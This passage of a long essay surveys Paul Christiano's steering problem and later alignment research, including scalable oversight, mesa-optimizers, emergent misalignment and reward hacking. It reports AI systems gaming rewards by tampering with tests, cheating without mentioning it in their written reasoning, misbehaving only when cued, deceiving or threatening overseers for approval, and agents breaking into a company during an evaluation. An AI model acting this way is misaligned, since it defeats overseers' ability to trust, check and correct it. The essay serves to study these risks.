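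Christiano expected approval-directed agents to handle mistakes better than goal-directed ones. If the overseer, Hugh, becomes apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent, Arthur, will behave half-heartedly. Hugh will soon notice, unless he approves of Arthur hiding the problem. A goal-directed agent with the wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the mistake. Arthur is also easier to change, because he will adopt a new way of reasoning, or even a new overseer, if Hugh approves.

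These advantages could disappear if Arthur searched hard for whatever would get a high rating. Hugh will sometimes approve of a bad action because he misunderstands it, and a thorough search would find those actions. Christiano's remedy was to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, and Hugh would not approve of a search for actions he would misjudge. Arthur cannot choose every step this way, since checking whether Hugh approves of moving a number from one part of memory to another would require moving more numbers. At that level, Arthur would follow fixed instructions or simple rules, as a goal-directed program also does.

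Christiano thought that probably the most important open question was whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without introducing goals inside it. There is much more data about what causes what than about what a user approves of. He also acknowledged that some methods would probably fail. For example, engineers might search through possible agents, treating each as a black box and testing its behaviour for signs of intelligence. They could select agents that earned approval in tests, but would have little control over why the agents earned it. He thought AI was unlikely to arrive that way, though he did not rule it out. Engineers now train large neural networks in an uncomfortably similar way, by adjusting them until their outputs score well.

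### A judge that grows with the machine

An approval-directed agent works best with a very capable overseer, and Christiano proposed finding one by bootstrapping. In *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, on Arbital, he suggests that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one. That agent can then oversee the next, and so on, until technology rather than the overseer limits the agents' intelligence.

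As in Christiano's design for learners, Hugh gets help from the machine he is judging. When he rates one of Arthur's proposals, he can consult another copy of Arthur, which he oversees in the same way. In practice, Arthur sometimes asks the real Hugh for a rating and learns from the answer. Arthur is not much help at first, but as he improves, so do Hugh's ratings, and Arthur learns from the better ratings.

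In 2014, Christiano had described bootstrapping more generally. People would find a weak solution to the steering problem, good enough to get some useful work out of their machines, and use that work to find a stronger one. At each stage, the people and machines would only have to steer something somewhat smarter or faster than themselves. He expected to work out much of this along the way.

A chain like this can also pass on errors. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of spoiling the overseer's judgment without anyone noticing, a chain of fifty steps would go wrong about two times in five. Christiano expected later overseers to catch earlier mistakes, which would lower this risk, but an overseer can catch them only if its own standards are still sound.

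### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky doubted that they would be. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he criticized a later version of bootstrapping, which combines many copies of a weak, well-meaning agent into a more capable system. He published the criticism with Christiano's replies inserted.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that good parts don't necessarily make a good whole. He used the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who speaks only English but follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese. The room may understand Chinese although the man does not. Yudkowsky argued that if the room orders from a restaurant, the man similarly has no way to express his own taste. A large group of kind people could carry out the steps of a program that none of them understood, and their kindness would have no effect on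 what the program did.

As a test, Yudkowsky imagined agents that each work for one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them, working in sequence, could invent "Hessian-free optimization", a way of training neural networks that requires advanced calculus. He thought they could do it only by blindly operating a machine that understood calculus, and then they could not judge whether the machine was using the method for good or evil.

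Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts are not enough. He thought that when a system becomes dangerous, it is because something in it searches for results in a harmful way. He hoped to start with agents that did no such searching and combine them without introducing any. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces, and he proposed to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

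Yudkowsky also expected machines to learn to deceive the judge. He thought that if a machine were much smarter than a group of people with an IQ of 90, and were trained to make them report high approval, it would "hack" them, because people are "not secure systems". Adding more judges would not necessarily help if the machine found a weakness they all shared.

Even an honest judge may be unable to see what is wrong. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine training an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run the program and count the cubes it solves. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile phone signals. He called this the "X-and-only-X" problem. People can easily reward X, and a careless team can stop there, but a careful team has to make sure the program was made for X alone, with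 no harmful extras that people would fail to notice.

Yudkowsky thought that a perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because it would have only that person's properties. This was the part of Christiano's approach that interested him most. But he thought that an AI able to imitate people perfectly would have to be smarter than they are, so engineers would need to build a dangerous AI before they could produce the imitation.

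Christiano agreed and did not rely on perfect imitation. His answer to X-and-only-X had two parts. The first, which he called informed oversight, was to have a smarter overseer with access to the weaker agent's reasoning detect whether an action had harmful purposes. The second was to use other techniques to find situations in which the agent was especially likely to fail badly, or evidence that it would not. He considered both problems hard, and said that if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced" that he was doomed.

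Christiano's *In defense of maximization*, on Arbital, gives a more practical defence of the judge. Like his design for learners and his reply to Dai, it relies on help from other AIs. He adds that slightly weaker systems should look for flaws in the approval process before the overseer evaluates a proposal, because some flaws would let a machine compromise the process immediately and permanently.

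This reply is strongest if the gap between judge and machine stays small. A commenter defending Christiano's side under Yudkowsky's post assumes that before engineers have an extremely intelligent AI, they will have a slightly less intelligent one that can help train it. Yudkowsky's example of easily fooled judges depends on a wide gap, but his Rubik's Cube example does not, because a hidden feature may be much easier to insert than to find, even for an inspector who is slightly smarter than the programmer.

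The two men also agreed that making an AI system safe could not slow it down very much. Yudkowsky recalled an earlier proposal to train a million predictors and compare their answers, which he thought would make the system a million times slower. Christiano agreed that this was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". He had already become pessimistic about that technique by then. Yudkowsky concluded that Christiano's approach did not work as it stood, but he remained excited about it and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

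A more recent essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, separates two ideas that Yudkowsky's criticism tends to combine. One is that an agent could be honest because its supervisors would want it to be. The other is "iterated distillation and amplification" (IDA), Christiano's later set of methods for building such agents. Someone who doubts that a chain of overseers will stay trustworthy can still look for another way to build an agent that cares about approval.

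### Scalable supervision

Meanwhile, a less ambitious version of the problem had reached mainstream machine learning. Steinhardt and Amodei, two of the critics at the 2013 meeting with MIRI, joined Christiano and three others in writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents that AI systems might cause (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They deliberately avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligence and chose five problems that researchers could already study in experiments. One was "scalable supervision", which they also called scalable oversight: the problem that arises when designers have a way to evaluate a system's behaviour but it is impractical to use often.

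Their example is a robot that cleans an office. The real aim might be for the user to be happy with the result after examining it for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training attempt. If training takes 100,000 attempts and each evaluation takes three hours, the evaluations would occupy 150 people for a year. Designers therefore use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to push the dirt under a rug. The robot should also throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it can't constantly ask people whether they have lost anything.

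The paper proposes "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", in which the learner sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes but has to do well in all of them. A cleaning robot might learn from a few detailed evaluations that asking the user "is the room clean?" usually predicts the result, and later that looking for visible dirt does too. It would also have to learn when these signals stop working. Hiding a mess would make the user's reaction a poor guide to the real reward, so a robot that understood this would have a reason not to hide messes. In a footnote, the researchers credit much of this discussion to an informal essay one of them had published on the AI control blog.

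Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments that a student could begin immediately. A program learning to balance a pole could receive its reward in a random 10 per cent of episodes, and researchers could see whether it learned nearly as fast as usual. A program playing an Atari game could receive very few direct rewards and otherwise rely on the score shown on screen. Researchers could then let the program alter the displayed score without changing the real one, to see whether it detected that the display was no longer reliable.

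They also suggested a hierarchy in which a top-level agent gives sub-agents tasks and rewards them for completing them. The top-level agent could learn from very few human evaluations, while the sub-agents would receive frequent rewards from the top-level agent. The researchers noted that a sub-agent might fail to serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent might fail to serve a human's.

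Two of Christiano's 2014 objections reappear almost unchanged in the paper's discussion of learners that try out risky actions. A human could check each action, but there might be too many, or they might happen too fast for a person to judge. That discussion omits his objection about complexity. The paper's definition of scalable supervision assumes that designers can recognize good behaviour if they spend enough time on it. That is reasonable for a clean office, where a few hours of inspection would reveal most of what matters, but the physics undergraduate could spend that long on the physicists' work and still not know whether to approve it.

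## What the question leaves out

Christiano's black boxes have abilities but no goals of their own, except that the reinforcement learner pursues reward. In *The steering problem*, the forum post that introduced his question, he admitted that people building these abilities into real machines "might well introduce undesired goal-directed behavior." They might do this by accident, or because giving a machine goals turned out to be the easiest way to make it capable.

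Christiano set this problem aside on purpose. He feared that nobody could state it precisely without guessing which techniques engineers would use to build AI, but he hoped somebody would try anyway. He found the steering problem easier than he had expected, which made him more optimistic about AI safety but also made him suspect that steering was a smaller share of the whole problem.

Christiano was already considering deep learning, in which engineers train large neural networks. He called it "very improbable" that the networks of the time would lead to human-level AI, but he wanted to know whether, if they did, they could also be made as useful as a human. He expected to find that the answer was yes under at least one natural assumption. Engineers now build the most capable AI systems with deep learning, so the part of the problem he left for later depends on that technique.

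*The state of the steering problem*, which Christiano posted on Arbital, asks what could still go wrong if somebody solved the steering problem. Parts of a system might behave badly because training had shaped them only to help the rest of it work. A reinforcement learner might also decide "at a key moment" that it cared about self-actualization instead of reward, much as many humans choose to do things other than reproduce, although evolution selected them for reproduction. Christiano did not know whether these were serious problems.

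### What an average hides

The 2014 text of *The steering problem* requires learners to match Hugh only "on average" or in expectation. A learner can meet either guarantee of good performance even if all its failures fall on the few decisions that matter most.

Suppose a bank makes 10,000 large payments a year, and 100 of them are frauds that it ought to block. Five clerks vote on each payment, and the majority decides. Each clerk is wrong about 1 per cent of payments, at random. The majority is wrong only if at least three clerks make a mistake about the same payment, which has a probability of

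10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001.

The bank can therefore expect one wrong decision every ten years, and it will probably be an honest payment that the clerks blocked.

Now the bank replaces the clerks with five copies of one machine. On average the machine is as accurate as a clerk, wrong about 1 per cent of payments, but the payments it gets wrong are the 100 frauds. All five copies approve every fraud, so the vote catches none of them.

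The contract for the question-answering box is stricter, because it forbids answers that are predictably worse than Hugh's. Anyone who knew that the machine missed frauds could say that it broke this contract. But an auditor who did not know where to look would find it right 99 per cent of the time. The reinforcement learner's contract applies after any series of observations, so it covers the decisive moments, but it measures only reward. A machine that seized control of its own rewards at such a moment would do better than the contract requires.

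Christiano recognized this gap too. On Arbital he asked whether anyone could design algorithms that would survive "a modest number of adversarial failures at any point", and he warned that different AIs might fail together. Engineers who run many copies of one program, as the bank did, should expect the copies to fail together.

### Goals that come from training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) later introduced terms for this part of the problem. It distinguishes what a system is for from what it is trying to do. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap is not trying to do anything. The paper calls a system an "optimizer" if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well by a standard contained in the system.

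Training searches for a neural network that scores well on the programmers' objective. The network it finds may itself be an optimizer, with an objective that no programmer wrote. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a "mesa-optimizer", from a Greek word they take as the opposite of "meta".

In their example, programmers train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things get the same score. If the programmers move the agent to mazes with blue doors and other objects that are red, it may go to the door or to a red object. In the second case, the agent can still navigate mazes but has the wrong goal.

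Training can therefore go wrong in two ways. The programmers may choose an objective that differs from what they want, as the conference organizers did when they measured satisfaction with a short survey. Hubinger and colleagues call this a failure of outer alignment. Or the objective may be fine but the trained network may pursue something else, as the seeker of red things does, which is a failure of inner alignment. Christiano's question is mostly about the first kind of failure, since he assumes that the boxes already exist and do what their contracts require.

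The second kind is especially hard to find in a black box. According to Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs. They were most concerned about a network that understands the programmers' objective and pursues it during training only as a means to a different goal. Such a network might perform perfectly until doing so no longer served that goal.

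Hubinger and colleagues did not claim to have found an optimizer produced by training. They wrote that the conditions under which training produces optimizers were very poorly understood, and that engineers might be able to avoid producing them. Like Christiano, they pointed to evolution and human beings, but only as an analogy.

### Misbehaviour that nobody taught

More direct evidence now comes from language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant wrote code with an unrequested security flaw, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in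 conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code, and these did not become misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code also showed no misalignment on the tests they used if the users in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. The insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause misalignment. They suggested that it matters whether the examples make sense without assuming that the assistant is malicious.

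The effect is real but less general than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known figure, a 20 per cent rate of misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the original researchers chose because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, which anyone can download. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of the large model DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

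GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both of their training runs. Those two each have more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) is consistent with this. It reports lower alignment scores in all four models it covers, and the two open ones have 235 billion and 397 billion parameters.

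The open models also learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had 93 per cent of the skill after 8 of 40 training steps and showed no significant misalignment until later. Seven runs produced misalignment, and in five of them the researchers could have stopped training before this happened and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. They conclude that developers can avoid the problem by not training for too long. This helps developers who know what to test for, but when Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one of the models they had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version.

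### From cheating to worse

In these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples. A reinforcement learner can also find bad behaviour on its own if that behaviour earns reward. "Reward hacking" means getting the reward without doing the task, for example by interfering with the tests that check a program instead of writing one that works.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on training tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They told models about cheats, either in their instructions or in invented documents, and trained them on programming tasks that Anthropic used for its own products. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic does not publish its models or those tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute therefore built an open version, described in *(Some)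 Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using four open models and programming contest problems that allowed three kinds of cheating.

In one set of runs, the researchers described the cheats to the four models and told the models not to use them. All four learned to cheat in most of their runs. In another set, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described the cheats. Two of the models then learned to cheat without any hints in their instructions, and two did not.

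Wider misbehaviour followed much less reliably. One of the worst models gave misaligned responses 12.8 per cent of the time, averaged over six tests. On a test called Frame Colleague the figure was 65 per cent, and on each of the others it was at most 5.5 per cent. Someone who saw only the average would not know how badly this model behaved in one kind of situation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) makes the same criticism of the eight questions most researchers use, because models with equal scores on them can misbehave in quite different ways.

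Golechha and colleagues also give reasons for caution about what caused the misalignment. A comparison model trained the same way, but with the cheats disabled, also became more misaligned, so the overall increase in the model that averaged 12.8 per cent was not clearly significant. In two of the four models, the invented documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found. Training on documents about cheating may therefore account for some of the effect.

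Some of the models write out their reasoning before they act. In several runs, a model worked on an honest solution in its written reasoning and then cheated without mentioning it. This matters for Christiano's hope that engineers might read a machine's reasoning.

Outside such experiments, AI systems have shown signs of a similar interest in scoring. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

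### Failures behind a cue

The imaginary bank's machine failed only on frauds. Dubiński and colleagues trained language models that fail in much the same way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20 per cent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when they asked for advice about boredom on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 per cent of the time when they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip".

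They then mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But when the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 25 per cent of the time. With the same instruction, it did so 22.3 per cent of the time even when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code.

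Developers might try to repair a misaligned model by training it on more good examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained one on 10,000 of them, and it then looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. With the request for Python, it gave misaligned answers only 0.41 per cent of the time, but that was still ten times the rate without the request. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had similarly found that safety training removed the misbehaviour from tests that resembled a conversation, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks.

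Another remedy is "inoculation prompting". During training, developers add an instruction that asks for or excuses the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun to use it. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can also create new cues for bad behaviour. They trained a model to answer questions as Hitler while instructing it to adopt an unexpected character when playing a role. Without the instruction, most copies rarely or never called themselves Hitler, but some copies did when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

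The remedy worked better when the model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Shown the original instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had learned from its own answers, compared with 21.6 per cent if it had learned from another model's. This may partly explain Anthropic's better results.

These are small experiments with deliberately bad data, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning. The experiments also do not show that the models have goals in the sense Hubinger and colleagues meant. A model that gives vicious answers may be imitating a vicious character instead of searching for ways to do harm. The difference hardly matters to a programmer who has only a contract to rely on, because a box that passes every standard test but misbehaves when its instructions look like code is not safe to use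 for writing code.

### Useful but not secure

Most of these cues were in prompts that researchers wrote to look for failures. A system that works well for ordinary users may still fail when someone, or something, is searching for its weaknesses. Ben Pace, who writes on LessWrong, thought this made usefulness the wrong focus. But he also said, in a comment on the 2018 version of *The steering problem*, that reading it was the first time he felt he understood what motivated Christiano's research.

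In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Pace (2019) responded to Rohin Shah's argument that people build useful things by understanding how the parts work and putting them together deliberately, so a better understanding of AI makes it more likely that AI will do what people want. Pace agreed that engineering normally works this way, but a badly built AI might be like a bridge that, instead of just falling down, looks for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers, and waits until it can collapse all at once.

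A rare failure is more dangerous when someone can search for it. Suppose a machine that handles a company's messages responds disastrously to one message in a million. If customers send 1,000 messages a day, the company can expect a disaster about once every three years. A thief with a copy of the machine can try ten million messages at home, can expect to find about ten that cause a disaster, and can then use them on every company that runs the same machine.

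Christiano's definition of usefulness partly covers attacks by outsiders. If a project has human opponents, they will attack H as well, and P has to do about as well as H against them. But P also faces an attack that H never does, because nobody can copy Hugh and test ten million messages on the copy. The contracts offer little protection, because a learner as good as Hugh on average may be much worse on questions an opponent has chosen. Christiano's 2014 text discusses machines that collude, but not outsiders who attack a finished system. He seems to have overlooked them, although his later question about adversarial failures would include them.

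Pace was more worried about opponents that training produces. He quoted a later essay in which Christiano warned that training keeps whatever performs well, and that a system seeking influence would perform well because that is a good way to get it. Anything designed to detect such systems has to understand more than they do, or they will learn to avoid detection.

For this reason, Pace doubted that every improvement in understanding makes a system more secure. He compared AI developers to prison guards who use prisoners for office work. If the guards start watching one office, they will get more useful work from it because they can reward good work and punish plotting. But prisoners who were digging a tunnel from that office can dig from another one. Shah added that developers who use tools for understanding models during training may select for models whose bad reasoning the tools cannot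 detect.

### Can people avoid building an opponent?

Shah's main reply was that "we can just not build powerful adversarial optimizers". He preferred to build AI systems that try to do what people want. If that proved impossible, people could limit the systems' power or not build them. He thought defending against a hostile and much more powerful machine should be the last resort. Developers would still need very low failure rates, since a random failure could produce an opponent, but no opponent would be working against them while they tried to prevent such a failure.

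This depends on gradual progress, as Shah acknowledged. He said he would be much less optimistic if he came to expect a sudden jump in ability.

Another commenter in the longer discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* replied that Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid building an opponent, and considered a machine badly designed if it would do harm once it became all-powerful. The disagreement was about how easy it is to avoid building one. The commenter quoted Soares, who compared the problem to a program with a dozen flaws. None matters in ordinary use, but an intelligent search might find all twelve and combine them to break the program. On this view, a machine can be dangerous without being hostile, just by searching hard for the best result, because the best result by almost any measure tends to be an extreme case that nobody considered.

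Shah found this explanation helpful, but expected powerful AI to be less single-minded. He thought a machine that pursued one simple goal would keep ignoring common sense and stop being useful long before it reached human level. A machine that was uncertain about its goal would avoid extremes, since an extreme outcome is good for only a few possible goals. He also hoped that AI failures would be visible but not catastrophic, so that people would learn what to look for.

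Experiments on language models partly support both sides. Visible failures have occurred, and researchers have learned much from them, as Shah hoped. But Pace warned against developers who fix each problem as it appears and then relax. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 good examples to fix a problem, but some of it still appeared when they asked the model for Python. They knew to check for this because they had put the insecure code into the training data themselves. A developer who did not know about the code would have had little reason to try that request.

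### Whose purposes?

Even a secure program with no unwanted aims could do harm if it served the wrong purposes. Christiano wrote in 2014 that machines above human level should serve "their owner's interests", and on Arbital that they should serve "human interests". These goals differ if an owner wants something that hurts other people.

His definition gives other people a little protection, because the new project must not have significant side effects beyond those it would have using H. But if a conference run by H keeps its neighbours awake for three nights, one run by P may do so too. The easiest definition of "well-motivated" makes this worse. It requires P to be as useful as any human with the same abilities, and for a person planning a fraud, the most useful human is one without scruples. A program that refused to help with the fraud would therefore fail the test, even though a decent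 Hugh would also refuse.

Christiano could answer that P has to be useful only for the tasks "we care most about", which presumably do not include fraud. Chantiel questioned this phrase in the comment about music and comedy under *The steering problem*. The same difficulty arises between people. Suppose everyone in a town cares most about their own work and ranks the cleanliness of the river twentieth. A program could be excellent for everyone's first five tasks, and so count as useful, without helping anyone look after the river.

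Christiano seems to have deliberately set aside the question of whose purposes count. He wanted to find out whether a machine could be made to serve anyone's purposes at all, and a programmer who can't do that for one owner is unlikely to manage it for many people. It is reasonable to start there, but a solution would be just as useful to people with harmful aims as to anyone else.

The owner may also be wrong about what would serve their own purposes, a problem Christiano discussed. His designs treat a person's judgment as final once that person has thought enough, so the designs depend on judgment improving with thought. To test how much this matters, he asked on Arbital whether anyone could design a system that would create a good world if its operators were simulations of young children who never grew up, and then asked the same about a dog.

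A machine could wait until ordinary children grow up and then ask them what is good for them. Christiano's simulated children never grow up, so the machine would have to find this out in some other way. A good babysitter does this every day, and won't serve ice cream for dinner even if the children vote for it. Most dog owners also believe they know some of what is good for their dogs, even though dogs cannot vote or explain themselves.

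Christiano was not sure that these questions were meaningful. If they are, then what is good for someone is not just whatever they would say after enough thought, and an adult's considered judgment may be a poor guide too. He asked whether, if the questions are not meaningful, people could really think they had crossed "a magical threshold" that children and dogs had not. He offered the examples partly as a test for the white-box methods that he did not yet know how to build.

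### Before human level

Christiano's question covers only machines that match or outperform humans, and Shah asked why he gave no argument about weaker ones. Christiano's 2014 text contains part of an answer. He thought people could keep making the decisions while machines were fairly limited, and could manage with weak solutions until machines became much smarter, faster or more numerous than people.

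Christiano had considered weaker machines, but he assumed without argument that they would be safe enough. The assumption holds as long as people keep making the decisions. It fails if people hand over work as soon as machines are good enough to save money, which may be long before the machines are as good as Hugh in every respect. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could do so whether or not anyone would call them human-level.

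A model's small size is only limited reassurance. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in large models, which suggests that weaker systems may be less prone to it. But the model that misbehaved 65 per cent of the time on the Frame Colleague test has 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek-V3.1. A model that small is unlikely to be a great threat by itself, but it could do harm if a company ran thousands of copies because they were cheap, or if engineers used it to help train and check its successor, as they would under Christiano's bootstrapping plan.

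## How Christiano replaced the question

Christiano never withdrew the steering problem, but he stopped organizing his research around it. He had predicted in the forum post *The steering problem* that a precise statement of the rest of the AI safety problem would "probably subsume" his own question. He later accepted that such a statement would depend on how engineers built AI, and he began with the techniques they already had.

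### Two faults

In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, Christiano compares several ways to organize research on AI control. He still recommends the steering problem, which he had found very useful in his own thinking, but he says it lacks precision and relies on well-defined black-box abilities that may not match the ones people develop.

Christiano had borrowed his definition of usefulness from the theory of computing, but the complaint about its precision is fair because nobody can run the test. There are no Hugh-level boxes, and nobody can list every project that might use H, so researchers who disagree about a design can't settle the disagreement by experiment. In 2014 he had proposed to address the other fault by gradually weakening the contracts. Now he proposed to work with existing AI systems, which researchers can take apart and measure.

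Christiano saw no control problem in existing systems yet, so almost any technique would appear to work on them. He therefore asked for techniques that are scalable, meaning they keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. A technique can still count as scalable if it makes each future system 1 per cent harder to deploy, but not if it relies on future researchers having new insights.

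AI can improve in more than one way, so a researcher has to say which improvements a technique should keep working under. Christiano chose simple ones that anybody could foresee, such as faster computers and better methods of optimization. For systems that learn from feedback, he suggested imagining the extreme case, a machine that always chooses whatever output gets the highest reward, and asking whether the technique would still work. He credited MIRI with a similar habit and considered it a great strength of their method.

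The exercise assumes that reinforcement learning will remain dominant, which Christiano called plausible but unlikely, and that nobody will get better at designing rewards, which he called implausible. He guessed that people would learn to direct AI by the time they learned to build it, even without special work on control. He compared himself to an engineer designing safety features for a future car, who would make no progress by assuming that the car will already have every reasonable precaution.

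Christiano also preferred this approach to building a research agenda around a long-term vision, as he thought MIRI had done. Most of the critics he knew rejected MIRI's vision itself, leaving the two sides no agreed way to settle the argument. He admitted that predicting progress brings back some of the steering problem's difficulties, but thought researchers could agree more easily when extrapolating from real techniques.

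### Measuring the gap

Christiano's new aim was to minimize the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can pursue other values. He thought this gap might appear because engineers could become especially good at building machines that pursue simple goals, or goals defined by the machine's own experience, such as a reward signal. If human values fit neither form, the most capable machines may pursue a crude substitute for them.

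Progress towards different goals is hard to compare, because a million paper clips and a good school have no common unit. Some goals may also be easier to achieve than ours, and no control technique could change that. Christiano therefore compared machines only on shared instrumental subgoals, which are things that help achieve many different goals. Money, electricity and secure computers, for example, are useful whether a machine's goal is to make paper clips or build schools.

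Suppose two machines each start with £1 million. One works for itself and has £1.5 million after a year. The other works for a town and has £1.4 million, which the town controls. The gap is

1 − 1.4 / 1.5 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 per cent. If both machines keep growing at the same rates for ten years, the town will have (1.4 / 1.5)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50 times as much as the independent machine. These figures are invented, but they show why Christiano wanted the gap to be very small.

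Shared subgoals also provide a way to compare systems that pursue different things, which Christiano's 2014 condition for machines above human level lacked. This comparison leaves out how well the town spends its money. Christiano thought that was acceptable because he expected catastrophes to come mostly from machines that fail to pursue these subgoals on people's behalf. But somebody still has to check that the town really controls the money, and a capable machine might be able to fake that control.

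He also considered a way to study the gap before powerful machines existed. A reinforcement learner that has a goal but cannot easily explain it would play a game with an AI assistant that has far more computing power. Researchers would try to design the assistant so that the learner does nearly as well as if it had all the assistant's resources. Christiano thought there was a good chance the analogy would fail, for example because the learner could pass its reward signal straight to the assistant, while people have no such signal.

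### The party planner and the driver

Christiano used two examples to show how a technique can fail to scale. In one, a user asks a reinforcement learner for a party plan and presses a button to reward it if she likes the result. He thought this would be fine for weak learners, though learners at the time were too weak to be worth the trouble.

If the learner becomes a world-class party planner, the user can no longer judge its work well. It may know, for instance, that the band she likes will play until after the last bus has gone. If she would still prefer a plan with that band, the learner has to offer it, even if another plan would be better, because it earns its reward by pleasing her. The learner might also deceive or threaten her to make her press the button.

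The learner has no such difficulty when it works for itself. If its income depended on parties, Christiano wrote, it would apply all its skill to throwing the most profitable party it could. So as the learner improves, its ability to serve itself grows faster than its ability to serve the user.

The other example is a car that learns by imitation. Engineers record the car's sensor readings and an expert driver's actions, and train a model to predict the actions from the readings. The car then does whatever the model predicts. Even an expert who expects the car in front to brake takes hundreds of milliseconds to respond to its brake lights, and the model learns the same delay. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 15 metres in half a second. A better learning program would only copy the delay more exactly. Christiano thought engineers could probably do better by giving the system goals,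 such as avoiding crashes and arriving quickly, and letting it find its own way to drive.

The car that imitates human drivers may be safe by human standards, while the party planner may turn against its user. Christiano counted both as failures because in each case a machine serving people falls further behind what the technology can do. People would have little reason to keep the imitating car if they could buy one that brakes sooner.

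### The aligned analog

In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides for the Future of Life Institute, Christiano (2017) turns the same aim into an engineering task. He begins with a "benchmark AI", which engineers might build from certain ingredients, such as a learning algorithm, without worrying about whether it serves human interests. The researcher has to use the same ingredients to build an "aligned analog" that serves human interests and is nearly as efficient as the benchmark. The analog should keep both properties as the ingredients improve.

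The benchmark AI replaces Hugh as the standard of comparison. Engineers can compare an aligned machine with its benchmark however capable both are, so Christiano no longer needs a separate rule for machines above human level. The disadvantage, he noted, is that each possible AI poses a different problem.

Christiano wanted aligned versions of whatever AI systems turned out to work. If researchers can provide them, nobody has to give up much to use aligned AI. If they can't, developers have a reason to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI will gain influence. People would then face a legal and political problem whose difficulty would depend on how close researchers had come to providing aligned versions.

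Christiano later described one benchmark in more detail: a system that searches for the actions whose results people would probably score highest, based on what its sensors would show. He thought a powerful version might decisively outperform people, but expected it to tamper with its sensor readings. He used such examples to work out how a particular design could cause trouble and then look for a safer variant.

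The slides take model-free reinforcement learning as their example. In this technique, a program learns which actions earn reward without building a model of the world to plan with. Christiano summarized the task in two lines of code and three dots:

```
from capabilities import RL
def hopefully_aligned_agent(expert):
    …
```

The first line imports a reinforcement learner, RL, as a black box from a library called "capabilities". The second line begins a function that takes an expert as input and, judging by its name, is meant to produce an aligned agent. The dots stand for the part that researchers still have to write. The code is very nearly the steering problem written as a program, since somebody has supplied the ability and the programmer has to make it useful.

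The human's role is different, however. In 2014, Hugh was the standard for the finished program, and the definition did not require anyone like him to help build it. By 2017, Christiano had made human oversight part of the problem statement. The code includes the expert as a component, and the standard of performance appears only on another slide.

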